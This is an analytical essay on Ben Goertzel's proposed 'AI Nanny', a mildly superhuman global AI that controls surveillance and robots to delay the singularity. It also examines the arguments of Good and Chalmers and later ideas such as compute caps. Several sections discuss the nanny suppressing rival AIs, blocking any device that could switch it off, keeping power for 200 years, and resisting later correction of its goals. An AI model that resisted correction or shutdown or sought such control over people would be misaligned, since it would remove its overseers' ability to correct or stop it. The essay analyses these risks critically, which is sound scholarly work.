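# Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny: the proposal to delay the singularity

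## The singularity debate Goertzel was answering

The AI Nanny is a hypothetical worldwide artificial intelligence, somewhat smarter than people but deliberately limited. It would protect humanity from dangerous technology and delay the creation of far more powerful AIs until people understood how to create them well. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, proposed it in 2011 and returned to it in a journal paper in 2012. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), he wrote that the idea irritated him, and that he had moved towards it "gradually and reluctantly" because he knew of no less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic.

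A narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle the range of intellectual tasks humans can. A superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in practically every field. The singularity, which the AI Nanny would delay, is a hypothetical period in which AI improves itself or its successors so fast that nobody can foresee the outcome.

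### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument that such a period could come. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself. That machine could do the same, and so could its successor. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

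Good had been thinking about that proviso for some time. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Three years later, Good (1962) thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. This idea of a single machine under world control is recognisably a forerunner of the AI Nanny. Unlike Goertzel, who wanted delay, Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early. He claimed that the survival of man depends on it, in the line that opens organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*.

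For decades people discussed all this mostly on internet forums and in popular books. David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, thought that academics were wrong to ignore it and tried to state the argument rigorously. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used three grades of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

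1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these spans to be cautious. In 2010, he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) read the argument as putting superintelligence beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive, but he treated Chalmers's outer limit as a forecast.

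Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to emulate it, and that if blind evolution produced human-level intelligence, deliberate design should be able to do so faster. The second premise rests on how people are likely to build AI. Programs and learning algorithms can almost always be improved, so whatever method produces a human-level system will probably produce a better one with a little more work.

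The third premise is Good's explosion, and it needs a further assumption that Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G be a measure of the relevant capacity, and suppose that humans can build a first system that exceeds them by a factor δ. If proportionality holds, every system in the series can build a successor such that

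G(next system) ≥ δ × G(present system),

and G grows without limit. A hundredfold rise takes log_δ 100 generations, which comes to 49 if each generation gains 10 per cent. If the gains halve each time instead, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement never reaches 22 per cent, however many generations follow, and nothing explodes. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious structural objection. He answered that small differences in ability seem to have large effects on design: the gap between Alan Turing and an average person was the gap between a computer and nothing of importance.

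That answer is suggestive at best, and many specialists were unconvinced. In an email survey of researchers who published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, 29 per cent thought the intelligence explosion argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), objected that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ and AI++. Chalmers did define them in the published article, but only by comparison with human intelligence. He conceded that the argument can fail if the measure of intelligence is rescaled, for instance logarithmically, and he offered the version in terms of G partly so that nobody would have to accept a single quantity called intelligence.

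People also use "singularity" more loosely than Chalmers did, for any period when technology changes so fast that its consequences become unpredictable. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to the loose sense than to Good's. In 2011, Goertzel used the word in both senses, worrying about synthetic biology and nanotechnology as well as self-improving AI.

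### Why a singularity might not happen

Chalmers asked what could prevent the explosion. Growth in intelligence might stall, or a runaway ability such as programming might not improve the abilities people care about, such as doing science or making peace. Or beings able to build something smarter might never build it. He was inclined to think this last possibility the most serious, and the defeaters are its possible causes. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war, a nanotechnology accident, or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational, which means they are reasons why beings able to create superintelligence might choose not to. Heّ included active prevention by legal, financial or military means among the motivational defeaters.

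He thought "the most likely defeaters are motivational", but added that it was far from obvious that there would be any.

The abstract of *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) begins with Chalmers's claim that if no singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason will be motivational defeaters. It then presents the deliberate creation of an AI Nanny as one plausible way this could happen. The abstract reports Chalmers's claim fairly but leaves out Chalmers's doubt that anything will stop the process. Goertzel glosses the defeaters as humanity or human-level AI abandoning the effort, but two items on Chalmers's own list fit the nanny better, and it would combine them. Chalmers noted that people might design AI+ systems to be disinclined to create successors, and that AI+ systems might be able to prevent further progress.

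Two of Chalmers's other remarks are less encouraging for Goertzel's proposal. He doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. He also allowed that a single AI+ with a strong wish to create greater AI+ might make a singularity inevitable if it came first, though existing AI+ systems could keep it in check if it came later. A nanny would therefore have to reach greater-than-human intelligence before any such system did.

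Chalmers discussed limiting AI as a safety measure, by building a system that answers questions or carries out set tasks and has no goals of its own. He thought this might be a useful first step but would probably be unstable in the long run, since someone would eventually build AIs with minds more like ours. Goertzel's nanny, by contrast, has goals, and one of them is to stop people from building such AIs.

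### Goertzel in 2011

Goertzel was himself trying to build AGI. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, an interview from June 2011, introduced him as chief executive of the AI company Novamente and leader of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. He was also chairman of Humanity+, an organisation of transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. He advised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of AGI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Ben Goertzel* (2020), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman introduced him as a former director of research at the institute.

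So he was both a builder of AGI and a colleague of the people most alarmed by it, and he shared considerable common ground with them. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, opened a published exchange with him, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), by listing what they agreed on. They agreed, among other things, that involuntary death is bad and avoidable with the right technology, and that humans are on a risky course in general.

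The nanny idea was in print by 20 April 2011, when *H+ Magazine* published an interview in which Goertzel discussed it with Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI risk. In the LessWrong discussion *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov*, one reader thought Anissimov was right to challenge Goertzel's certainty that he could design a nanny that worked, but also thought Goertzel was right that a nanny would probably take less understanding than the full alternative. People have continued to disagree about these points.

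The magazine published the full statement, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, later in 2011, and IEET reposted it on 5 September. The academic version appeared in 2012 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, volume 19, number 1, pages 96–111, as part of a symposium on Chalmers's article. In the magazine, Goertzel gave the nanny a term of 200 years, and one of his premises was that permanent restraint is undesirable, but in the 2012 abstract he also described a nanny designed to forestall the singularity "eternally".

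### The answers already on offer

Goertzel granted that an AI nanny would be risky and invited his readers to name something better, so his case depends largely on whether he assessed the existing answers fairly.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularised the term, recommended "fine-grained relinquishment", which means deliberately giving up the development of selected parts of a dangerous technology while the rest goes ahead. Goertzel doubted that anyone could enforce it. He wrote that government regulators are slow and unsophisticated and can't keep up with technology. People also need less and less money, education and intelligence to cause great destruction, which makes selective bans harder to police every year. He quoted Kurzweil's admission that the right granularity was the "most challenging issue to resolve", but disagreed with him that people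 could resolve it without a machine's help.

This is hardly a rejection, since the nanny would enforce something like Kurzweil's policy. But relinquishment was only part of Kurzweil's answer to the dangers of AI. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) quotes him as expecting AI to be so intimately embedded in human bodies and brains that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". Goertzel omits this from his summary of Kurzweil and brings in the merging of humans and machines only later, through someone else's attack on it.

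Bill Joy, a computer scientist, and Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, wanted to give up far more. According to Goertzel, they believe that technology has gone far enough and that going much further is bound to make humans obsolete or destroy them. He objects on practical grounds that the world consists of competing states and corporations, so if some stopped, many others would carry on. If the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology next year, he wrote, China and Russia would most likely see this as an opportunity rather than follow its example.

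Chalmers had heard much the same at the West Point military academy. The cadets and staff he talked to agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. A conversation at one academy is weak evidence of what governments would do, but it shows that others shared Goertzel's worry.

Even so, this is the least generous of his summaries. He treats two writers as holding a single view, labels them "techno-pessimists", and cites one article by Joy and nothing by McKibben. His example also concerns a country that stops alone, so it doesn't rule out a ban that the major powers agree on. Later in the same article, he predicts that governments will find it a lot easier to cooperate in installing the nanny once the world's leaders see the risks. If that is right, they should also find it easier to cooperate on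 a ban.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, proposed to solve the problem by building what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals are good for humans and stay good as it improves itself. Goertzel picked out two parts of the programme: an AI whose friendly goals would survive repeated self-modification, and a specialised AI that would work out an integrated value system for humanity from the values and aspirations of all human beings.

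Goertzel had taken this seriously for years. The front matter of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* includes Goertzel's endorsement of it as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". By 2011 he disagreed about timing. Friendly AI seemed to him to need "astounding breakthroughs" in mathematics and science, while human-level AI, molecular assemblers and synthetic organisms might arrive through a series of moderate breakthroughs and ordinary engineering. The dangerous technologies would then arrive before Friendly AI, and humanity would need some protection in the meantime.

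Supporters of the institute could admit that the work might be premature and still want it done. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) recorded, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said that even if this was not the ideal time to build tools for the problem, doing nothing would be much worse. Goertzel doesn't really answer this argument in the article, and perhaps doesn't need to, since his plan would let the research continue under the nanny's protection. But his standard of proof looks uneven. He describes Friendly AI as "guaranteed (or near-guaranteed)" to stay friendly, and faults it because nobody knows how to achieve that. When critics point out that a nanny might misread its own goals, he replies that the only question is whether it is better than the alternatives.

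Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher and a good friend of Goertzel's, agreed with the pessimists that advanced AI would probably supersede humanity, but he thought this essentially inevitable and urged people to welcome it. As Goertzel describes it, de Garis's *The Artilect War* sets "Terrans", who value the continued existence of humanity above all, against "Cosmists", who ask why anyone should regret giving way to successors that are more intelligent, more creative and perhaps more ethical. A third group, the "Cyborgists", hopes to avoid the choice by merging with the machines, and Goertzel places Kurzweil nearest to them. De Garis thought this hope largely a delusion. He argued that the known laws of physics would in principle allow a grain of sand to compute many orders of magnitude more than the whole human race does now, so the human part of any hybrid mind would soon stop mattering. He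 had also argued, in 2005, that the chance of a vastly superhuman mind caring about human benefit was vanishingly small, and he pointed to the way people treat less intelligent creatures.

Goertzel does not directly dispute this reasoning. He replies that the Cosmists may not get their successors, because a software flaw or an engineered organism could kill humanity and leave behind no greater mind, or no life at all. That gives a Cosmist good reason to want caution, but it does not answer de Garis's harder claim that humanity will be superseded even if everything goes well. A nanny that must one day hand over control to a more intelligent AI would only postpone that question.

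## What an AI Nanny would be and do

Goertzel described the nanny in 2011 as a list of five features, the last of which is a list of seven goals. He called it a simplified and idealised sketch of "a fairly general class of systems", and he expected a real nanny to have properties he hadn't listed and perhaps to lack some that he had, so a gap in the list doesn't refute the idea. But several of the items conflict, and anyone designing a nanny from the sketch would have to decide which ones to prioritise.

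The name compares the AI to a nanny, who watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. Under the AI Nanny's supervision, technology would keep advancing but would not get out of control. Goertzel called this restrained version of the singularity a "Surge", a word he borrowed from the transhumanist Max More.

### Intelligence, surveillance and robots

The nanny would have general intelligence "somewhat above the human level, but not too dramatically so". It would need to be smarter than people to understand what they are building and sometimes stop them, but not much smarter, because Goertzel thought nobody could predict what a massively superhuman mind would do. He used the phrase "mildly superhuman" in both the article and the 2012 abstract, and in the article he suggested that the nanny might be roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes.

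A mind that stands to humans as humans stand to apes is more than mildly superhuman. It is well on the way to full superintelligence, which Chalmers marked by the gap between humans and mice. In his reply to the commentaries on his article, he also imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, did in five years. He put that being at least as far above people as people are above dogs. Chalmers nevertheless classed the nanny as AI+, one grade below full superintelligence, which fits "somewhat above the human level" better than it fits the comparison with apes.

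These animal comparisons shouldn't be taken too literally. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the guest editor's preface to the journal issue, changed Chalmers's mouse to an ant, and Goertzel qualified his own comparison with "maybe" and "qualitatively speaking". Still, *Narrow AI Nanny*, a later paper that proposes using narrow AI for the policing instead, objects that Goertzel's nanny is "still superintelligent" and not easy to control. That objection is fair if Goertzel meant his comparison with apes at all literally.

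Different parts of the proposal depend on different gaps in intelligence between the nanny and humans. Goertzel relies on a wide gap when he argues that the nanny could supervise human researchers, but on a narrow one when he argues that building it would be only a very large engineering project, without the uncertainty that comes with a massively superior mind. He also wants the nanny to listen when people tell it that it has misunderstood its instructions. That seems to require a narrow gap too, since it is hard to picture a person taking such advice from an ape.

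The nanny would be connected to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical places, so that it could find dangerous work wherever people were doing it. It would control a "massive contingent of robots", such as service robots and teacher robots, and would have links to home and building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. Goertzel doesn't explain each item, but the nanny would need some way to intervene, and the same machines could also grow food and build houses. He lists no soldiers, police or weapons. A system with these connections would hardly need them, since it could lock a laboratory's doors, cut off its power and stop the cars from bringing its staff to work.

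Most of this equipment would exist anyway, and the nanny would connect to it. Goertzel thought this fortunate. He argued that Stone Age people needed no government because they were few and had few dangerous tools, and that the technologies that later made government necessary also made it possible. He expected the technologies that make a nanny necessary to make it possible too. Because the nanny would rely on existing equipment, its reach would be uneven, which he doesn't discuss. It would be strongest in rich, automated cities and weakest in places with few cameras and old-fashioned locks, where people with something to hide could move.

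The nanny's architecture would include an explicit set of goals, and it would choose the actions it "rationally calculates" will best achieve them. This design is attractive because its builders could write down its purpose, although whether the goals would stay fixed is a separate dispute.

Awret wrote that Goertzel wants AI constrained both internally and externally, in Chalmers's terms. Internal constraints are the values that designers give an AI. External constraints limit what it can affect, for example by confining it to a virtual world, an approach that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy examined in the same journal issue. The nanny in the 2011 sketch has only internal constraints. It has access to nearly everything and acts as the external constraint on everyone else's AI. People's protection against the nanny would therefore depend almost entirely on its seven goals.

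### The seven goals

In slightly shortened form, Goertzel gave the nanny:

1. a strong inhibition against modifying its preprogrammed goals;
2. a strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its general intelligence;
3. a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
4. a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers;
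5. a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals;
6. a strong inhibition against actions with results that a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew about the action beforehand;
7. a mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

The two inhibitions against changing itself are meant to keep the nanny roughly as its builders made it. But the limit on its intelligence applies only to rapid change, and Goertzel doesn't say what counts as rapid. If the nanny improved by 1 per cent a year on Chalmers's measure G, it would be about seven times as capable after 200 years. Goertzel is no more exact elsewhere in the article, where he says that the nanny couldn't "radically" modify itself or become "dramatically" more intelligent.

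The mandate to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity makes the nanny much more than a guard. Chalmers described it as a system for monitoring and preventing further attempts to build AI+ until people understand the risks better, without mentioning this mandate. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI* lists the components of the design and mentions "nurturing humanity", but it also leaves the mandate out. In Goertzel's version, the nanny would have to run something like a health service and much of the economy. People also die involuntarily in wars, murders and road accidents, so a nanny that fully carried out the mandate would intervene in much more than laboratories. It would probably need advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology, which are among the technologies it is supposed to keep under control.

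Parts of the mandate might even conflict with each other. If people stop dying and go on having children, they will need more food and housing every year, but a strong majority might oppose a limit on births.

Goertzel still had a reason to include it. He argued that people could put up with a long wait because, if the nanny worked well, they wouldn't die in the meantime and would be having "a pretty good time". If the nanny were only a guard, people would have to do without the benefits of greater AI and would get only safety in exchange.

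Goertzel says the nanny's job is "to protect us from ourselves and our technology", but its mandate to prevent threatening technologies is oddly worded for that purpose. It covers technologies that threaten the nanny's ability to achieve its goals, and none of the other goals is simply to keep people safe. An engineered plague is covered because it would cause disease and involuntary death, but a propaganda system that kept a dictator in power for good might not be, if it killed nobody and left food plentiful. The mandate would certainly cover encryption that the nanny couldn't read and any device for switching the nanny off.

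Later in the article, Goertzel in effect adds an eighth goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. In reply, Goertzel says that the nanny would be smarter and more powerful than any human, and that its goals would include keeping things that way for 200 years. This goal may follow from the ban on threatening technologies, but it has a drawback that isn't apparent from the list. Goertzel counts "fundamental enhancement of the human mind" among the great promises of technology, and the nanny would have to stop people from enhancing their own minds enough to rival it.

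### Handing over, or never handing over

The ban on threatening technologies is hardest to reconcile with the duty to hand over control. An AI more intelligent than the nanny could probably overpower it, and preventing such an AI is a large part of the nanny's purpose. Yet the nanny must have one to hand control to by the end of the 200 years, so somebody must be allowed to build it.

Goertzel expected humans to develop the nanny's successor themselves, over two centuries of research under the nanny's protection. They could do a good deal of theory without threatening anyone, but they would eventually have to build and test trial versions, each of which would be a potential rival to the nanny. Goertzel wanted people to learn how the nanny behaved in practice before they trusted it with much power, and the same caution must apply to a more intelligent successor.

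The two mandates are compatible on one reading. If the nanny hands over control willingly, it achieves one of its own goals, so an AI that waits for the handover doesn't threaten those goals. The nanny would then license some superintelligence projects and suppress the others, and it would need a standard for choosing between them. The only one in the handover mandate is greater intelligence. The mandate doesn't require the successor to be good for humans, though the purpose of the delay is to find out how to build one that is. The nanny could perhaps infer this condition from its other goals, for instance by reasoning that a strong majority would oppose a handover to a hostile machine, but it seems strange to leave the condition to inference.

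The list also leaves a loophole, because it forbids the nanny to raise its own intelligence rapidly but not to design a separate system that is more intelligent. The nanny could therefore build the successor itself, and "within 200 years" would allow it to do so in the first decade, although Goertzel assumes elsewhere in the article that the nanny would serve its full term.

Goertzel described the nanny differently in the abstract of his 2012 paper, where he gave no date. The nanny would either delay the singularity until humanity "more fully understands" how to bring it about in a positive way, or forestall it "eternally". According to GreaterWrong, the delay could end at a set time, under a set of conditions, or never. Tying the delay to understanding makes more sense than picking a round number, but then somebody has to judge when humanity understands enough. A nanny with superhuman intelligence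 and control of the world's infrastructure would be in the strongest position to make that judgement, whoever officially held the power to do so.

A permanent nanny would need a different list of goals. Removing the handover mandate would also remove its conflict with the ban on threatening technologies, making the permanent nanny the more coherent of the two designs. But Goertzel's 2011 article gives a reason to reject it, since he argued there from the premise that permanent or very long constraints on technology are undesirable. The loose limit on intelligence also becomes a serious problem without an end date. At 1 per cent a year, the nanny's capacity would grow a hundredfold in about 460 years. Unless its designers forbade growth altogether, the nanny would slowly become the kind of superintelligence it was built to prevent permanently.

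Goertzel probably included the permanent option because he was responding to Chalmers, who had asked what might prevent a singularity over the next few centuries. A nanny that steps aside after 200 years only postpones it. In the paper's abstract, Goertzel suggests only that people may come to find a nanny desirable as technology progresses.

### A secret laboratory

Suppose a nanny built to the 2011 list has been running for ten years, and many diseases are still incurable. It discovers that a private laboratory is a few months from completing an AGI more intelligent than the nanny. The laboratory has told nobody. Its AGI would probably speed up medical research enormously, and most people would want it for that reason if they heard about it.

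The ban on threatening technologies gives the nanny a clear reason to close the laboratory, because the new AGI might take control of the world away from it. Because of the limit on its intelligence, the nanny can't improve itself quickly enough to catch up with a more intelligent rival, so if it waits until the laboratory finishes, it may be unable to act at all. The inhibition against modifying its goals also prevents it from making the decision easier by dropping one of them.

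The mandate to abolish disease and involuntary death gives the nanny a reason to let the work continue, because the new AGI might cure illnesses that kill people every day. It also gives the nanny a reason to worry, because an AGI that went wrong might kill many more people than it saved, so this goal alone doesn't settle what the nanny should do. The duty to hand over control is another reason to let the work continue, since the nanny needs a more intelligent AI to hand control to and the laboratory has nearly built one, 190 years before the deadline.

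The nanny would also have a strong inhibition against closing the laboratory if a strong majority of people would oppose the closure. Goertzel doesn't say how large a strong majority is, so it isn't clear whether 55 per cent would be enough. The outcome also depends on what people are supposed to know, and Goertzel specifies only that they know about the action in advance. If they knew only that the nanny was about to shut down a project that might cure cancer, they would surely object, but many would change their minds if they also knew that the project had a one in ten chance of producing a machine that seized control of the world.

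GreaterWrong paraphrases this goal more broadly, as a reluctance to act against humanity's "extrapolated desires", meaning what people would want if they were better informed or had thought harder. A nanny that worked this out could set aside what nearly everybody actually thought. Goertzel's wording gives the nanny less freedom to do that, but it has a bias because it applies to actions, and leaving the laboratory alone may not count as an action. The majority could then stop the nanny from closing the laboratory but not from letting it carry on.

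Finally, the laboratory's scientists might learn what the nanny intends and protest that it has misunderstood its goals. They would argue that their AGI is not a threat but the successor the nanny has been waiting for. The nanny has to consider this with an open mind, but it doesn't have to agree, and it might reasonably discount advice from people who stand to gain so much. The scientists also wouldn't get the chance to argue their case if the nanny acted without warning.

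The ban on threatening technologies, backed by the limit on the nanny's intelligence, supports closing the laboratory. The handover mandate, the majority clause and probably the mandate to end disease support leaving it open. Goertzel calls three of the goals strong inhibitions and four of them mandates, but he gives no order of priority, even between inhibitions and mandates. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are ranked, though they still cause plenty of trouble in his stories.

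This is more than untidiness, because the nanny chooses its actions by calculating which of them best achieves its goals. Where goals conflict, it can't calculate what is best until somebody has told it how much each goal counts. Let p be the chance that the new AGI would seize control, W the weight that the nanny gives to keeping control, and B the weight of the medical benefits lost by closing the laboratory. If only these matter, the nanny closes the laboratory when

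p × W > B.

Suppose p is one in ten and B is 5. If W is 100, the left side is 10 and the nanny closes the laboratory. If W is 20, the left side is 2 and the laboratory stays open. The programmers' choice of W changes the decision even though the facts are the same.

Strictly ranking the nanny's goals would avoid the need to weight them, but it would produce results Goertzel is unlikely to have wanted. If preventing threats always came first, even a tiny chance of a takeover would be enough reason to close a laboratory, and nobody could ever build the successor. The nanny might have to allow a popular project that would destroy the nanny itself if following the majority always came first.

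The nanny might compromise by taking over the laboratory and continuing the work under guard, using early results for medicine and withholding the finished AGI until people had studied it properly. This is probably closest to the spirit of the article. But the nanny would choose this course only if its designers had decided how to weigh safety against lives and public opinion. They would have to decide before switching it on, because its inhibition against changing its goals would make it resist later corrections.

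### Finding a threat and recognising it

In the example, the nanny finds the laboratory in time and understands what is going on there. Some people Goertzel discussed the idea with doubted that a nanny could do either.

One complaint was that the surveillance technology would be too hard to build. Goertzel replied that surveillance was advancing very fast for reasons unrelated to an AI Nanny. He recommended David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* for a "rather compelling argument" that before long everybody will be able to see what everybody else is doing.

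This is a reasonable answer to the claim that worldwide surveillance is impossible, but it isn't quite an argument for the nanny's kind of surveillance. In the world Goertzel attributes to Brin, people can all see one another, whereas the nanny would see everybody and nothing in the specification lets anybody watch it. One reader who commented on Goertzel's article preferred mutual surveillance. He proposed replacing the nanny with total transparency, material abundance and faster communication among people, and thought this more likely to succeed than a race to build the nanny before anyone else built an AGI.

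Surveillance also has to be very nearly complete if one rival AGI is enough to end the nanny's control. Suppose that 1,000 groups try to build one over the 200 years, and that the nanny has a 99.9 per cent chance of catching each of them in time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Even if the nanny has a 99.99 per cent chance of catching each group, the chance of a miss is still just under 10 per cent.

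People can be good at hiding what they do. Another reader of the article quoted press reports about criminals who seized disused internet addresses, sent millions of emails from them and disconnected soon afterwards. He thought such activity was hard or even impossible to trace as it happened. The nanny would be far more capable than the human investigators those criminals were hiding from, but it could reason only from what its sensors picked up, and a computer running a dangerous program looks much like a computer running any other. The mandate to end scarcity might reduce the number of attempts, since people who have all they need have less reason to want destructive technology. It would do less to discourage people who build AGI out of curiosity or ambition, or because they believe it will do good.

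The other complaint was that if somebody created a technology smarter than the nanny, the nanny might not recognise it in time to stop it. Goertzel answered that the nanny is, by hypothesis, significantly smarter than people. He asked readers to imagine a friendly and highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

This is a better answer than it may seem, because the nanny only has to understand the people trying to build a superintelligence, not the finished superintelligence itself. Those people are less intelligent than the nanny, and it can stop them early, without waiting to find out whether they would succeed.

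Supervision works less well when the builders don't understand what they are making. Chalmers pointed out that people might produce human-level AI by copying a brain in detail without much understanding of how it works, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by routes quite unlike the human one. Even a supervisor who understood such a project somewhat better than its builders might misjudge the result.

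The comparison also leaves out time. People, unlike chimps, get better at their projects from one century to the next, and they would have 200 years of new science and increasingly capable narrow AI. The nanny may improve only slowly, so a comfortable lead over humans in its first year could be much smaller by its 150th. It could, however, hold back the science and the tools as well, but that would also slow human progress on the problem that the delay was supposed to give people time to solve.

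Goertzel's answer assumes that the nanny starts out ahead of everything it has to supervise. Chalmers thought a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time anyone had built a nanny at level n, he would expect an ordinary AI at level n + 1 to exist already. A reader of the 2011 article made a similar point less formally. He expected several human-level AGIs to appear at around the same time, some of them warlike, and saw no reason why the nanny should be the most powerful.

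At the handover, the nanny must examine an AI that is certainly more intelligent than itself and decide whether to give that AI control of the world. This puts the nanny in the position of the chimp. It would need a way to test a mind it can't fully understand, and the humans who are supposed to have spent 200 years preparing for that day would understand that mind even less.

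## The five premises of the argument for building one

A nanny with conflicting goals might still be worth building if everything else were worse, and Goertzel argued for it on those terms. In his 2011 article, Goertzel gave five premises, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
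3. As technology advances, humans become less and less able to monitor its development worldwide and to forestall radically dangerous events.
4. An AI Nanny is a significantly less difficult technological problem than an AI, or any other technology, that would very probably launch a full positive singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on the development of new technologies is undesirable.

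Goertzel concluded that trying to build a nanny is "probably a good idea". The premise about long constraints is a value judgement, and the other four are factual. He thought all four seemed likely, though none was certain.

The premises may each be likely but unlikely to all be true. If the four factual premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. They aren't independent, because rapid technological progress is evidence for several of them, so the real figure would be higher. The conclusion could also be right even if a premise were false. For instance, if people turned out to be fairly good at monitoring dangerous technology, a nanny might still be better at it.

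### What the premises leave out

All five premises could be true and building an AI Nanny could still be a bad idea, because none of them is that a nanny can be built. The premise about difficulty only compares building a nanny with achieving a positive singularity, and the nanny could be much easier but still too hard to build. Goertzel called the plausibility of building one "a different matter", although elsewhere in the article he guessed that people could have one in a couple of decades if they really tried.

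His conclusion is about trying to build a nanny, and it can be reasonable to try something that will probably fail if failure does little harm. A failed search for a new medicine costs money and leaves most patients no worse off, but a failed nanny might be a powerful AI with worldwide surveillance that misreads its goals and resists correction. Goertzel imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny started, when nobody could undo the mistake. He answered only "Oops." This is candid, but the argument needs some estimate of how likely that mistake is and how much harm it would do.

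The argument also depends on the premise that no better option is available. Goertzel defended this premise at length by reviewing the proposals of Kurzweil, Joy, Yudkowsky and others. People have since proposed other options, one of which bears directly on his claim that nobody can halt technology.

### Stopping some technology without stopping all of it

That claim is hard to dispute if taken literally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper on destructive inventions. He wrote that a complete stop would require something close to an end of inventive activity worldwide, which he called hardly realistic.

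But a nanny would let most research continue and prevent only the dangerous parts, so Goertzel needs the stronger claim that people can't prevent even those parts by themselves. Bostrom thought limited restraint could make sense. His example was laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that might let people make bomb material with less energy or in a smaller plant. He thought it sensible to discourage the research because the world would gain little from slightly cheaper nuclear power and could lose a great deal if more people could make bombs. He also recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the defence arrives before the threat or soon after it.

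With AI, the temptation to go ahead is much stronger. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) argued that humanity should not build strong AI unless somebody could show that it was reliably stable and obedient. He would have welcomed an indefinite postponement, but he thought history gave little reason to count on one, because strong AI would give its creators immense power and arms races are hard to resist. Chalmers similarly wrote, in his 2012 reply to the commentaries on his article, that somebody would probably eventually produce an unconfined AI more intelligent than humans.

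In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre set out a way to prevent this. He is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He pointed out that the only known way to make powerful general AI is to train very large neural networks with enormous amounts of computation. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but the specialised chips for this work are scarce and extremely difficult to make. A single company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them, and only a few firms, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. Aguirre compared large amounts of computation to enriched uranium.

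Aguirre proposed two caps. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train an AI, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A group of computers working at 10²⁰ operations a second would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10²⁷ operations. When Aguirre published the proposal in March 2025, no AI system had used that many operations in training.

The chips would help to enforce the caps. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, and a regulator could use the signed messages to locate the chip. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed answer within that time can't be more than 150 kilometres away. The makers could also limit the size of a cluster by designing chips to connect only with others on an approved list. Chips could be built to stop after a set amount of computation unless the regulator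 renewed their licence. Aguirre noted that renewal could require signatures from several regulators, so that no single one controlled the system.

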